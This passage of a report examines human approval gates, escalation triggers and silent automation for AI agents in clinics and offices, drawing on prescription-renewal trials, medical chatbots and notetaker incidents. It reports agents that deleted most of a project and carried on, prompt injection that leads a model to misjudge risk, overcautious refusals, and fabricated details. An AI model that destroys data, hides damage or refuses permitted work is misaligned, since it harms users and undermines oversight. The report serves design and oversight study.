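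Problems with the user's review were a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports involved both. One prompt showed the user a request to run a setup script but not the potentially harmful code inside it. In another case, a user turned off delete protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project.

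Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40 per cent described permanent loss of some or all of the data. Recovery was easy in 31 per cent and took substantial effort in the rest. In 68 per cent of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on after the damage as if nothing had happened.

These reports can't show how often approval works, because users have no reason to report a bad command they refused or automatic approval that did no damage. Automatic approval appears in over a quarter of the reports, but we can't tell how much riskier it is without knowing how many people use it. In the reports, people turn to it after facing hundreds of prompts in a session, many of them unreadable, and they turn off all the prompts at once.

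Zhong and colleagues propose to move the approval decision to the end of the session. Their system, YoloFS, lets the agent work on what looks like the real files while it stores every change separately. The user then sees which files the agent added, changed or deleted, and accepts or discards the changes. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes were still waiting for the user's decision. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before with fewer interruptions.

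This works because the user can review effects instead of commands, and because nobody relies on the files in the meantime. It doesn't work for reading secrets, because a password can't be taken back once the agent's operator has seen it, so YoloFS asks before the agent opens sensitive files. A clinic could similarly hold the orders from a visit until the doctor has finished with the patient, then show the doctor their combined effect on the patient's medication list. But it can't hold a prescription for long if the patient is already on the way to the pharmacy.

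### Sorting actions into tiers

A clinic won't estimate six quantities for every order, but it can sort kinds of action by facts that are easier to establish. The size of L depends partly on whether anyone can undo the action and how many people it reaches. Who bears the loss affects how far the clinic can trust its own judgement about accepting the risk. The tiers below are one way to sort actions by these facts.

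| Kind of action | What the software does | In the clinic | At the furniture company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, and affects only the person who would approve it | Goes ahead and keeps a log | A reminder on the doctor's own list | A draft agenda in the manager's folder |
| Easy to undo, but affects colleagues | Goes ahead, tells them, and offers an undo button | A task for the practice nurse | A provisional booking of the van |
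| Hard to undo once someone relies on it, or the loss falls on an outsider | Waits for one person | The prescription, the referral, the message to the patient | The email to the hotel |
| Impossible to undo and seriously harmful, or reaches many people at once | Waits for two people, with time to investigate | A message to every patient who takes amlodipine | A large payment to a new supplier |

Reach matters because the loss from an error grows with the number of people affected, while the cost of review hardly changes. If an error in a routine message costs a patient $5, and the other figures stay the same, reviewing a message to one patient prevents six cents of harm, and reviewing the same message to 400 patients prevents $24. On this calculation alone, the single message could go out unreviewed. It is in the third tier because a few such messages contain a dose, and the software may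 be wrong about which ones.

AWS instead lets agents read without permission, has one person approve low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. Having a person approve every low-risk change seems excessive for a clinic where each visit could produce several. Letting agents read without permission seems too lenient. Leaked secrets made up 17 per cent of the harmful operations that Zhong and colleagues classified, and the referral that disclosed a patient's past depression began with the software reading her record.

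Fixed rules should assign an action's tier, not the model that prepared the action. AWS recommends this because hidden instructions in a document could cause a model to classify a dangerous request as low-risk. An AI scribe can also get a drug's name wrong by mistake and still report high confidence in the order, so high confidence shouldn't exempt an order from review. Low confidence can still be a reason to stop an individual action that would normally go through.

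AWS also recommends limits on standing permission. Each grant should cover a specific operation, the riskiest operations should be ineligible or need renewed confirmation, and people should be able to withdraw a grant. AWS advises against granting permission for a whole type of action, which would rule out the doctor's instruction to "always file follow-ups". An instruction to "book a blood-pressure check at this practice four weeks after a dose change" is narrow enough for him to foresee what it will do.

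A designer can sometimes move an action down a tier by reducing what it does. When LookOut couldn't identify a day and time for a meeting, it showed the relevant week and let the user choose. Similarly, software could hold a provisional appointment at the sleep clinic without sending the referral letter. The patient would keep her place in the queue, and her medical history wouldn't be sent until the doctor had read the referral.

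### What the calculation leaves out

The most obvious difficulty is that nobody knows p very well. Two AI judges given the same instruction found errors in 28 and 55 per cent of the same notes. People may also disagree about which actions are dangerous. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the pragmatic one rated 87 of the 125 actions safe and the cautious one rated 45 safe.

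A rough estimate of p is often enough. In the invented clinic, with a doctor who catches 60 per cent of wrong orders, asking is worthwhile whenever p is above about 0.7 per cent. With a doctor who catches 10 per cent, it is worthwhile only above about 4.4 per cent. If the clinic believes that between 1 and 4 per cent of its orders are wrong, asking is worthwhile with the first doctor but not the second, wherever p falls in that range. The clinic does need to know which doctor it has, and d, the share of wrong orders the doctor catches, may be harder to measure than p. An average can also hide a rare disaster among many trivial errors, so a clinic should treat a wrong dose of a dangerous drug separately from a wrong pharmacy.

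A more serious problem is that whoever does the calculation may not bear the loss. The clinic pays for the doctor's time, but the patient takes the wrong tablets. If only $100 of the $500 loss reaches the clinic, through complaints and repeat visits, the clinic will count just $1.20 of prevented harm per order and save money by not asking the doctor. That would be the wrong decision even if the arithmetic were right, because L has to include everyone's losses. Someone outside the clinic's finance department should probably estimate it.

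Waiting for a person's approval can also harm patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing* quotes the founders of Doctronic, which renews prescriptions with AI, as arguing that "the status quo is the biggest risk" because 125,000 Americans a year die from not taking their medication. They are right that a late renewal can do harm, so a review that delays one isn't automatically the cautious choice. But the company estimates that only about 30 per cent of the problem comes from difficulty getting a prescription. That share includes patients who can't afford the drug, and removing a doctor's approval wouldn't help them.

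Some decisions should also wait for a person whatever the result of the expected-cost calculation. A family doctor shouldn't let software report a parent to social services, even if the software makes fewer mistakes than the doctor. The family is entitled to a decision from someone who can explain it and could have decided otherwise. The expected-cost rule doesn't account for that entitlement, because it includes only the reviewer's role in catching errors.

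However, this objection could apply to nearly every action in a clinic, since nearly all of them matter to someone. If the doctor has to decide all of them in person, he will decide most of them badly, and a parent gains little from a human decision that took one second. The exception therefore seems to make sense only for a short list of decisions, and the clinic should give the doctor enough time to investigate those.

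### How many correct cases are enough?

The more orders the doctor checks without finding an error, the lower the error rate the clinic can infer when deciding whether to stop asking him. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is at least 5 per cent only if p is below about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 250 cases without an error, the clinic can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below about 1.2 per cent, and after 1,000, below about 0.3 per cent.

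This assumes that the reviewer would have noticed every error. If he catches only a fraction d of them, a clean record bounds p·d, so the upper bound on p is 3/(n·d). With 250 cases, the bound is 2 per cent if the doctor catches 60 per cent of errors, and the invented clinic should still require approval at that rate. If he catches 10 per cent, the bound is about 12 per cent. A careless reviewer makes the software look ready to act without approval sooner, because he misses its errors.

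With a $500 loss and the 60 per cent doctor, the clinic should stop asking for approval once it can show that p is below 0.7 per cent, which takes about 680 cases in a row with no error found. With a $5,000 loss, it takes about 6,800. The cases must also be of the same kind and come from the same version of the software. Two hundred and fifty repeat prescriptions are little evidence about referrals, and an update to the model may introduce new errors.

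Checking a sample of actions afterwards can miss a rise in errors. Suppose a clinic's software handles 1,000 renewals a month without prior approval, and a doctor later checks 10 per cent of them. An update raises the error rate from 0.5 to 2 per cent. About 20 wrong renewals then go out in the first month, and if the doctor catches 60 per cent of the errors in his sample, there is a 30 per cent chance that he finds none. The clinic should therefore return to full review after every substantial update, rather than wait for the sample to reveal a problem.

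### Utah's trial of prescription renewals

Utah plans to remove human approval in stages with real patients. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, lets Doctronic's AI renew existing prescriptions for 12 months, with one possible extension of up to another 12. Patients prove their identity online and photograph their medication label. The system checks for a more recent prescription, asks about side effects, and looks for interactions with other drugs.

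The trial is limited to lower-risk prescribing. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), it covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. In the invented clinic, it could have renewed the patient's amlodipine at 5 mg but not raised the dose to 10 mg.

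The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) describes a trial with three phases. In Phase One, a physician approves every prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In Phase Two, a physician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it, and in Phase Three, physicians check a random sample. In this report's terms, Phase One is an approval gate and the later phases are audits. The company must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next phase.

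Published accounts differ on how many cases this takes. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that Phase One covers the first 250 patients and Phase Two the next 1,000. Medical Economics (2026) reports 250 decisions in each class of drug. If Healthesystems is right, Phase One has little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs. Even if there were no errors, those cases would put an upper bound of 1.2 per cent only on the average error rate across all the drugs. A drug with 20 renewals and no errors could still have an error rate of about 14 per cent. If Medical Economics is right, the 1.2 per cent bound would apply to each class separately, which is much better evidence.

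Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the trial's first five months, all from Phase One. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. In the other 9 per cent, physicians wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. A second physician then reviewed these cases. At least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 per cent of all the cases where the AI recommended it.

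The 97 per cent figure is biased in the system's favour, because the second review could only raise it. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician looked at a renewal only if the first had held it back. Nobody seems to have rechecked the 91 per cent that the first physician approved, which is where any missed errors would be. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each case on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about a symptom, they were unlikely to notice. The state has since begun an independent review. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also examined whether renewals should require access to the patient's existing health record.

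Even at face value, these results don't meet the 3/n bound's requirement of a clean record. If two physicians had reviewed 200 recommended renewals and both had doubts about 6 of them, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate would run from about 1 to 6 per cent. A doubt isn't necessarily an error, though. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the trial, says that the company rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". By then nobody had reported a serious safety incident, but the office had no robust evidence of benefit. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit.

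The AI's refusals also matter, because patients who need the drug have to wait longer for it. The AI passed 28 per cent of requests to a physician instead of recommending renewal, and physicians considered 31 per cent of those decisions, or about 9 of every 100 requests, overly cautious. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This may well help patients, but the tuned system would make decisions that the old one never made, so its track record for that kind of case should start again.

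In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board called for the trial's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the trial, saying it is already safe because a physician reviews every decision. That argument is reasonable for Phase One if the physicians catch most errors, which nobody has measured, but it does not justify Phase Two.

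The move to Phase Two would reduce protection much more for some patients than for others. If a physician finds a mistake the day after a 90-day renewal, the pharmacy may not have dispensed the tablets yet, or the patient may have taken one. When a drug causes harm over months, catching the mistake at that point is nearly as good as stopping the order beforehand, and nobody has to wait. But a day may be too long if the drug has become dangerous because of something the patient started taking last week. Utah could therefore move some drugs to Phase Two well before others, and keep requiring a physician's approval for any drug that can do serious harm in a single dose.

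## Passing a case to a person while the system is running

A month after the dose change, the clinic's automated telephone line calls the woman with high blood pressure to book a check. The line books these appointments without human approval because a wrong one is easy to undo. During the call, she mentions that she has fainted twice since Monday. Booking her for next Thursday would now be a mistake, although it is the same kind of action as every other booking that week.

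Passing a patient's call to a nurse is an escalation. An approval gate stops every action of a certain kind, such as every prescription, whoever the patient is. In an escalation, the software hands over a particular call because of something in it or missing from it. A gate on every booking would waste the nurse's time, and a list of action types couldn't single out the one booking that needs a nurse. But escalation relies on the software to recognise that something is wrong, and a call it wrongly let through looks the same in the log as a call with no problem.

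### What sets off an escalation, and how it fails

The clinic could put "fainted" on a list of words that always send a call to a nurse, and might add certain drugs and any threat of self-harm. Fixed rules like this are easy to write and check, but they can miss a patient who hints at self-harm without using an obvious word for it, such as one who says "they'd all be better off without me." They also send some calls to a nurse unnecessarily, as when a patient mentions that her sister fainted at a wedding.

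A rule can also miss cases because it checks the wrong information. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a Google chatbot that interviews patients by text before an appointment. The study excluded mental-health complaints and known pregnancies. Two of the 114 patients who started turned out during the chat to meet these exclusions. The reason for the visit in their charts wasn't what they wanted to discuss, so a rule that checked only that reason would have missed both.

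Software could instead escalate whenever it has low confidence in its own answer. In a simple version of the expected-cost rule, if a wrong answer costs R times as much as asking a person, the software should escalate whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R. With R = 4, the threshold is 75 per cent. The rule needs an accurate estimate of that chance, and language models' estimates are often inaccurate.

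In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) gave eight models records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and judgements about toxic comments. Each model predicted the decision and then chose whether to act on its prediction or escalate. When the prompt stated the prediction's likely accuracy, GPT-5-mini escalated about half the time at 53 per cent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same company, escalated about half the time at 91 per cent. A clinic that swapped one model for the other could greatly change its nurses' workload without changing its rules.

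Without that figure, the models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 comparisons. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated on average, estimating its accuracy at 80 per cent when it was actually 78. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 points on one group of loan applications and overestimated it by 27 points on one group of comments. A vendor that quoted only the average would hide both errors.

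GPT-5-mini's share of correct choices rose from 64.7 to 87.1 per cent when the prompt stated the relative costs and the model was allowed to reason for longer. Training a small model to work through the cost calculation made its choices almost perfect, but only when the prompt supplied the accuracy figure. Without it, the model made up a figure and chose correctly about 84 per cent of the time. An AI scribe that has misheard a drug's name also lacks an accuracy figure.

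Asking a speaker to repeat an unclear answer can lose information. Wanten, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Postcataract Patient Journey Using AI-Driven Teleconsultation*, studied Dora, a voice agent that telephoned cataract patients in Maastricht after their surgery. If Dora had low confidence that it had understood an answer, it asked again, up to twice. Two patients said that they had new floaters, which are specks drifting across their vision and can be a sign of complications. Dora failed to capture their answers and asked again, and both patients then said no. About six patients in that round of calls had new floaters, so repeating the question lost about a third of these cases. It would have been safer to send any call with an unclear first answer to a clinician, whatever the patient said next.

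The system could also pass a case to a person when the transcript disagrees with the patient's record. This trigger would fire on nearly every deliberate change, such as the new dose of amlodipine, and would miss any error that the software had copied from the record. The comparison works better for facts that a visit can't change. In the study by Brodeur and colleagues, AMIE told a patient that the date of a past operation was in the future, an error that checking a calendar would have caught.

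A caller may ask for a person. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that records these requests and its own clarifying questions, then uses fixed rules to decide whether a transfer is appropriate, rather than transferring the caller on a keyword alone. The record resets when the subject changes. Companies have a reason not to transfer every caller immediately, since some ask for a person out of habit before describing the problem. But if the rules required two requests on one subject, a caller who asked once about a bill and once about a delivery would not be transferred. In a clinic, it seems better to ask one question, such as whether the matter is urgent, and then transfer the call whatever the answer, because the patient may want a person for a reason the software doesn't ask about. Dora sensibly required a clinician to review the call if a patient asked something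 it couldn't answer.

Missing consent should also stop the software, for example when a patient's husband joins a recorded visit late. To detect this, the software has to recognise a new voice and find no consent logged for it. It will fail if it treats two voices as one, or if the scribe fills in the consent entry by default. While the software waits for an answer, the recorder keeps recording him without consent, so the software should pause the recording before it alerts the doctor.

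### Ninety caught, 495 false alarms

Suppose the clinic belongs to a group whose telephone line handles 10,000 calls a week, and 1 per cent of the callers, or 100, need to be passed to a person. The trigger flags 90 per cent of those callers (its sensitivity), so it catches 90 and misses 10. It leaves alone 95 per cent of the other 9,900 (its specificity) and flags the remaining 5 per cent, which makes 495 false alarms.

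Only 15 per cent of the 585 calls the nurses receive are from people who need a nurse, because so few callers need one in the first place. A nurse who has taken five false alarms in a row may pay less attention to the sixth call, much as a doctor does when given too many approval requests.

At six minutes a call, 585 calls take 58.5 hours. If the line is open 50 hours a week, that is enough work for an average of 1.17 nurses. With one nurse, the queue would keep growing. Two nurses would be busy only 59 per cent of the time, yet about 43 per cent of flagged callers would wait, because calls arrive in clusters. With three nurses, about 13 per cent would wait. The waiting figures come from the Erlang C formula, a standard call-centre planning tool, which assumes that calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up. A manager who sees two nurses idle for two-fifths of the day may want to cut one,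 but the line would then stop working as a way to reach a person.

The group could also adjust the trigger. This table compares the original setting with two invented alternatives.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Nurse hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 80% | 98 | 2 | 1,980 | 208 |
| 90% | 95% | 90 | 10 | 495 | 59 |
| 70% | 99% | 70 | 30 | 99 | 17 |

Moving from the middle row to the top row finds eight more callers but takes about 149 more hours of work, or nearly 19 hours per additional caller. That could be well worth the time if the callers may be having strokes, but not if they want to change their address.

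Ufonia, the company that makes Dora, set its thresholds to be cautious. Wanten and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, compared Dora's calls one week after surgery with clinicians' own telephone consultations for the same 87 patients. Dora flagged 51 of them. The clinicians found a concern in one of the 87, and Dora had flagged that patient. If Dora had replaced the first round of calls, clinicians would have had to contact 51 patients instead of 87. The reported sensitivity of 100 per cent is based on that one patient, so its 95 per cent confidence interval starts at 20.7 per cent.

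Better speech recognition would not remove most of these false alarms. Other clinicians listened to the recordings of 100 first-week calls without seeing Dora's verdicts, and the published accuracy figures imply they wanted a review in 44. Dora recommended a review in 56. Many of the false alarms therefore seem to come from Dora's questions and from the lack of follow-up questions a clinician would ask.

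A trigger based on a conversation can't catch a problem the patient hasn't noticed. Four weeks after surgery, Dora's calls missed four patients who needed an unexpected change in their care. Three of them had no symptoms, and the clinic found their complications only by examining the eye with a slit lamp.

Some triggers check the software's own replies. *From general to specific* describes SSPEC, a medical chatbot that alerts a nurse if its reply resembles known uncertain answers, if a second language model judges it risky, or if it fails a check against the hospital's own information. In a randomised trial, these checks had a sensitivity of 85.0 per cent and a specificity of 99.8 per cent. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 replies were risky, the checks would catch 85, miss 15 and raise about 20 false alarms, so a nurse would have good reason to take each alert seriously. But recognising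 a doubtful sentence is probably easier than telling from a telephone call that someone is ill.

There is little independent evidence on how such handovers work with real staff. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 28 reports. Of the reports that met its definition of an agentic system, only two tested nurses and AI working together live. None of the 28 examined what happened to patients' complaints or claims after an AI error.

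### Who answers, and by when

The person who receives the case needs the authority to act on it. If the fainting patient's call goes to a receptionist, who can only pass it on, the patient has to wait again. A nurse can bring the patient in today or call an ambulance. If the nurse thinks the new dose caused the fainting and can't change it herself, she needs a quick way to reach a doctor.

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes two arrangements. ASHABot answers questions from community health workers in India, and when it can't answer one, nurse-midwives vote on a reply. This suits a general question that can wait, but it would be dangerous for an urgent one, since each nurse-midwife could leave it to the others. Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan, assigns each conversation to one general practitioner,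 who must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can take over. This makes a specific doctor responsible for checking the replies on time, but the service can handle only as many conversations as its doctors have time to follow.

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends showing the reviewer the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the agent's past actions. For a live call, the most useful information is the patient's own statement, "I've fainted twice since Monday", and her recent change of dose. The nurse also needs to know what the software has already told the patient and whether she is still on the line. The agent's reasoning can come last, because it may be wrong and could lead the nurse to the same mistake.

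The deadline should depend on when delay starts to do harm. Suppose the software holds a prescription because the dose looks wrong, the patient takes her last tablet tonight, and the pharmacy closes at six. Her doctor might have until four o'clock to answer, and a duty doctor until half past five, which leaves half an hour to send the order. The fainting patient is still on the telephone, so her deadline is a minute or two.

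AWS advises designers to plan for unanswered requests by passing them to a second reviewer or using a safe default. It lists workflows without a time limit as a mistake, because the agent can stall indefinitely. It also recommends monitoring the queue's length. If neither reviewer answers, the software can stop, take a safe step or proceed.

| Case | Stop | Take a safe step | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
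| The patient has fainted twice | End the call with nothing booked | Tell her how to get urgent help, and alert the duty doctor | Book next Thursday |
| The dose on a prescription looks wrong | Send nothing, so she runs out | Send a few days' supply of her last confirmed dose | Send the doubtful order |
| The email to the hotel mentions a discount that nobody approved | Send nothing, so the hotel waits | Send only the agreed delivery date | Offer the discount |

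Stopping is fine when a delay does little harm, as is probably true for the hotel, but it is a poor choice when the software is the patient's only contact with the clinic. Proceeding makes the escalation pointless, because the software then does what it would have done without the warning sign. The lack of an answer doesn't count as approval. A clinic might still let an action that is easy to undo, such as a provisional booking, proceed after a weak warning.

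A safe step is often the best of the three, but someone with the right authority has to approve it in advance. A few days of the old dose would suit most patients, but not a patient whose doctor had stopped the drug because of a bad reaction. A designer therefore can't choose one safe step for every held prescription, and some drugs may have no safe step.

### A telephone line under audit

The US Social Security Administration runs one of the largest telephone lines that combine automation with staff. A chatbot answers 74 common questions, and callers can ask for an employee during business hours. If the expected wait is over five minutes, the line offers a callback. The agency's inspector general examined the year to September 2025 in *Social Security Administration’s Telephone Metrics* (2025).

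Automation handled almost 2.9 million calls a month, up from about 300,000 the year before. Employees answered 9.3 million calls from people who stayed on hold and returned another 23.8 million. But about 25 million calls ended without service because the caller hung up, missed the callback, never received one or found all the lines busy. Roughly three calls failed for every four that reached an employee, though one person may account for several failures.

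If staff don't return a call by the end of the day, the agency cancels the callback instead of moving it to the next day. A caller who accepted a callback at three o'clock may therefore still be waiting for a call that nobody intends to make. Cancelling a callback is a form of stopping, and it would do less harm if the agency told the caller.

The agency's main measure left out much of the waiting. In September 2025, the average time to answer was 7 minutes, but this counted everyone who accepted the first offer of a callback as waiting zero minutes. People who stayed on hold waited an average of 19 minutes, and callbacks came after about an hour. SSA OIG found that the published figures were accurate by the agency's definitions. Service also improved over the year, especially after July, when the agency assigned about 1,000 employees a day from its local offices to the line.

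The audit doesn't show how often the chatbot failed to hand over a call when it should have. A caller who hangs up satisfied with a wrong answer from the chatbot counts as served. The agency's post-call survey can't show these missed handovers either, because callers who speak only to the automation don't receive it.

### g-AMIE and the physician who approves

Vedadi and colleagues tested a medical interviewing system that leaves every decision about the patient to a physician. Their system, a version of AMIE called g-AMIE, asks about symptoms and history by text but may not give individual advice, such as a diagnosis or treatment recommendation. A second AI agent screens each reply for such advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, the system writes a summary, a proposed diagnosis and plan, and a draft message to the patient. A physician reads these alongside the full transcript,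 edits them, and either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation.

g-AMIE has an approval gate and not an escalation trigger, since every case waits for a physician. The physician can do the review later, which saves the cost of watching live. But a patient who describes signs of a heart attack during the interview can't wait for that review, so a clinic would need a separate trigger for emergencies.

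Actors played each of 60 invented cases three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care physician who had recently started independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The human interviewers had to follow the same ban on advice and write the same documents as g-AMIE. Experienced physicians then reviewed the results without knowing who had done the interview, and other physicians rated the outcome.

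| Measure | g-AMIE | Physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 71.7% | 91.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, as judged by an AI rater | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Draft message accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |

Reviewing g-AMIE's cases took physicians about 40 per cent less time than full text consultations had taken in an earlier study. The results are encouraging for the interviewing software, but much less so for the approval step. The physicians' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13. Independent raters thought that 43.3 per cent of the messages to patients had not been edited appropriately.

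The physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, and they often added advice to seek more urgent care. Some of their other edits may have been reasonable choices that the raters would not have made. They had no special training for the task. In interviews, they said they wanted more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient. A physician who doubts one answer may only need to ask one question, but the two options on the screen didn't allow that.

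The comparison put the human interviewers at a disadvantage. Doctors normally examine and advise patients as they talk, but these doctors had to type, withhold their opinions and work in an unfamiliar format. The cases were invented and had known answers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study. Vedadi and colleagues warn against using it to judge how well clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

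Brodeur and colleagues tried a later version of AMIE with real patients at a Boston clinic. Unlike g-AMIE, it could tell patients about possible diagnoses, so a physician watched every chat live. The physician had to stop the chat if anyone was at immediate risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. Nobody had to stop any of the 100 completed chats, but clinic staff had already screened out emergencies. By the same 3/n calculation as for prescription renewals, up to about 3 per cent of such chats could still need stopping.

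The physicians nevertheless spoke to three patients, once to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct the date of the operation. A system that could only continue or stop would not have allowed these remarks. But a clinic can't save much time if a physician has to watch all of every chat.

The patients' clinicians were supposed to read the transcript and summary before the appointment. They completed surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those they said they had not had a chance to read either. Those patients may have left out symptoms because they assumed the clinician already knew about them.

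## Actions that take effect without anyone deciding

The clinic's telephone line books blood-pressure checks without staff approval. The clinic's managers chose this, the patient hears the date during the call, and the practice nurse sees the booking on her list. Suppose an update also makes the line email a summary of each call to the patient's emergency contact. Nobody at the clinic decided to send these summaries, and the patient finds out about them when her sister, who is her emergency contact, phones to ask about the fainting she mentioned on the call.

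The software handles both the bookings and the emails by itself, but people knowingly chose to automate the bookings. The emails are silent automation, because they take effect without the people responsible for them or affected by them deciding on them or being told.

The same action can be silent for one person and not for another. If the furniture company's sales manager sets a notetaker to join all his calls, he knows about the recordings, but the hotel's staff may not.

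In workflows that start from a conversation, silent automation takes four forms: recording that starts by itself, summaries shared by default, records written or coded without review, and downstream systems that act on a saved record. One incident can involve several of these, often without any malfunction.

### Recording that starts by itself

In September 2024 a doctor's AI notetaker recorded a meeting at an Ontario hospital where he had not worked for fifteen months. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025) describes the events, based on the hospital's report. When the doctor left in June 2023, the organiser of this regular meeting about liver patients didn't remove him from the invitation. The invitation went to his personal email address, contrary to hospital policy, so the meeting stayed in his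 personal calendar. He later installed Otter on his own device, and the software found the meeting link through the calendar.

On 23 September Otter joined the meeting and recorded physicians discussing seven patients. Scassa notes in *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* that the doctor himself did not attend. Afterwards Otter emailed a summary, with a link to the full transcript, to all 65 people on the invitation.

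The doctor had decided to use a notetaker, probably for the meetings he was attending at the time. Nobody decided to record this meeting, and he no longer had the authority to record it.

Meeting assistants often join meetings automatically by default. *Pre-Meeting Setup*, a guide from Fireflies, another vendor, says its notetaker joins every calendar meeting that has a video link unless the user changes the setting. Calendly's *How to set up Notetaker* describes a similar default. Coworker's *Configuring network level notetaker settings* describes a more cautious default, under which the notetaker stays out if no authorising user is marked as attending. That rule might have kept Otter out of the hospital meeting if the calendar no longer listed the doctor as attending.

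If a meeting has a waiting room, the host has to admit the notetaker before it can capture anything, according to Fireflies. But the host may be the person who forgot that the notetaker was set to join. Michigan Public's *Class-action suit claims Otter AI secretly records private work conversations* describes a complaint against Otter alleging that its notetaker may join without the active consent of anyone present, including the host, if the host has linked an Otter account.

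Don Vosburg, a technologist at Carleton College, tried to reproduce the problem after a faculty member reported that Otter had joined a meeting uninvited. Vosburg (2026) reports in *An Uninvited Guest* that he couldn't make the Otter app join undetected. It announced itself, appeared in the participant list and needed the host's permission. Otter's browser extension and website did record without notifying the other participants, but only after he had pressed a button or switched on automatic recording. He concludes that somebody in the reported cases probably made a choice once and forgot it. That seems right, and it means that the person who can stop the recording may not know they need to.

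A recording can also start without a scheduled meeting. In 2018 an Amazon Echo, a speaker that takes spoken commands through the Alexa assistant, recorded a couple in Portland, Oregon, and sent the recording to one of the husband's employees. WHYY's *Amazon Echo recorded and sent couple’s conversation* reports that the couple were talking about hardwood floors and learned of the recording when the employee phoned to tell them to unplug their devices. In a letter to two US senators, Amazon (2018) explained how this happened.

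| What the software thought it heard | What the Echo did | What nobody had decided |
|---|---|---|
| Its wake word | Began sending audio to Amazon | To start recording |
| A request to send a message | Asked "To whom?" | To send anything |
| A name from the contact list | Asked whether that name was right | Who should get it |
| "Right" | Sent the recording | To confirm |

The Echo nominally had an approval step, but it took the answers to its questions from the same background conversation as the request. Its light ring should also have lit up, but only someone looking at the device would have noticed.

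Amazon called such events "exceedingly rare" and knew of fewer than ten complaints about Alexa mishearing a conversation as a request to send a message, although people spoke to Alexa billions of times a month. The true number of errors is probably higher, because a sender may never find out if the recipient deletes a strange recording without mentioning it. The Portland couple found out only because the recipient phoned them. Rare errors also add up at that scale. If each of the four mishearings had a one in 100 chance and they were independent, all four would occur together once in 100 million attempts, or ten times in every billion.

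GigaLaw's *Senators Question Amazon About Echo-Recording Incident* quotes the senators' letter, which worried that the device had "performed precisely how it was designed". The speech recognition clearly failed, but the senators had a point about the rest of the design, which let the device send a message based only on overheard talk.

### Summaries shared by default

Lindsay Waninger, an environmental scientist in New Jersey, lost her job in a video meeting on 3 February 2025. In August 2026 she sued her former employer, Marathon Engineering & Environmental Services, for gender discrimination. The following account is her side of the dispute, and no court has decided whether it is true.

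The Employer Handbook's *That Time an AI Note-Taker Turned a Termination Call* (2026) summarizes a complaint about a call in which an administrator lost her job. According to the complaint, she had switched on Fireflies to record the meeting and take notes. Three company representatives joined, and one told her that the job was not "working out". She left the call, but the others stayed on and Fireflies kept transcribing. One described the ideal replacement as "hopefully a relatively strapping young man". Fireflies later emailed her a link to the transcript, including the part after she had left.

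If the complaint is accurate, somebody decided to record the meeting, but apparently nobody decided to keep recording after she left or to send her what followed. Parker Poe's *Your AI Notetaker Is Still Listening* (2026), a law firm's alert to employers, says the notetaker "did what it had been configured to do", but a person may not have chosen that configuration. Fireflies' *How to configure your meeting recap email settings* lists "Everyone on the invite" as the current default for its recap emails, which includes people outside the company. The published accounts of the complaint don't say which setting Marathon was using.

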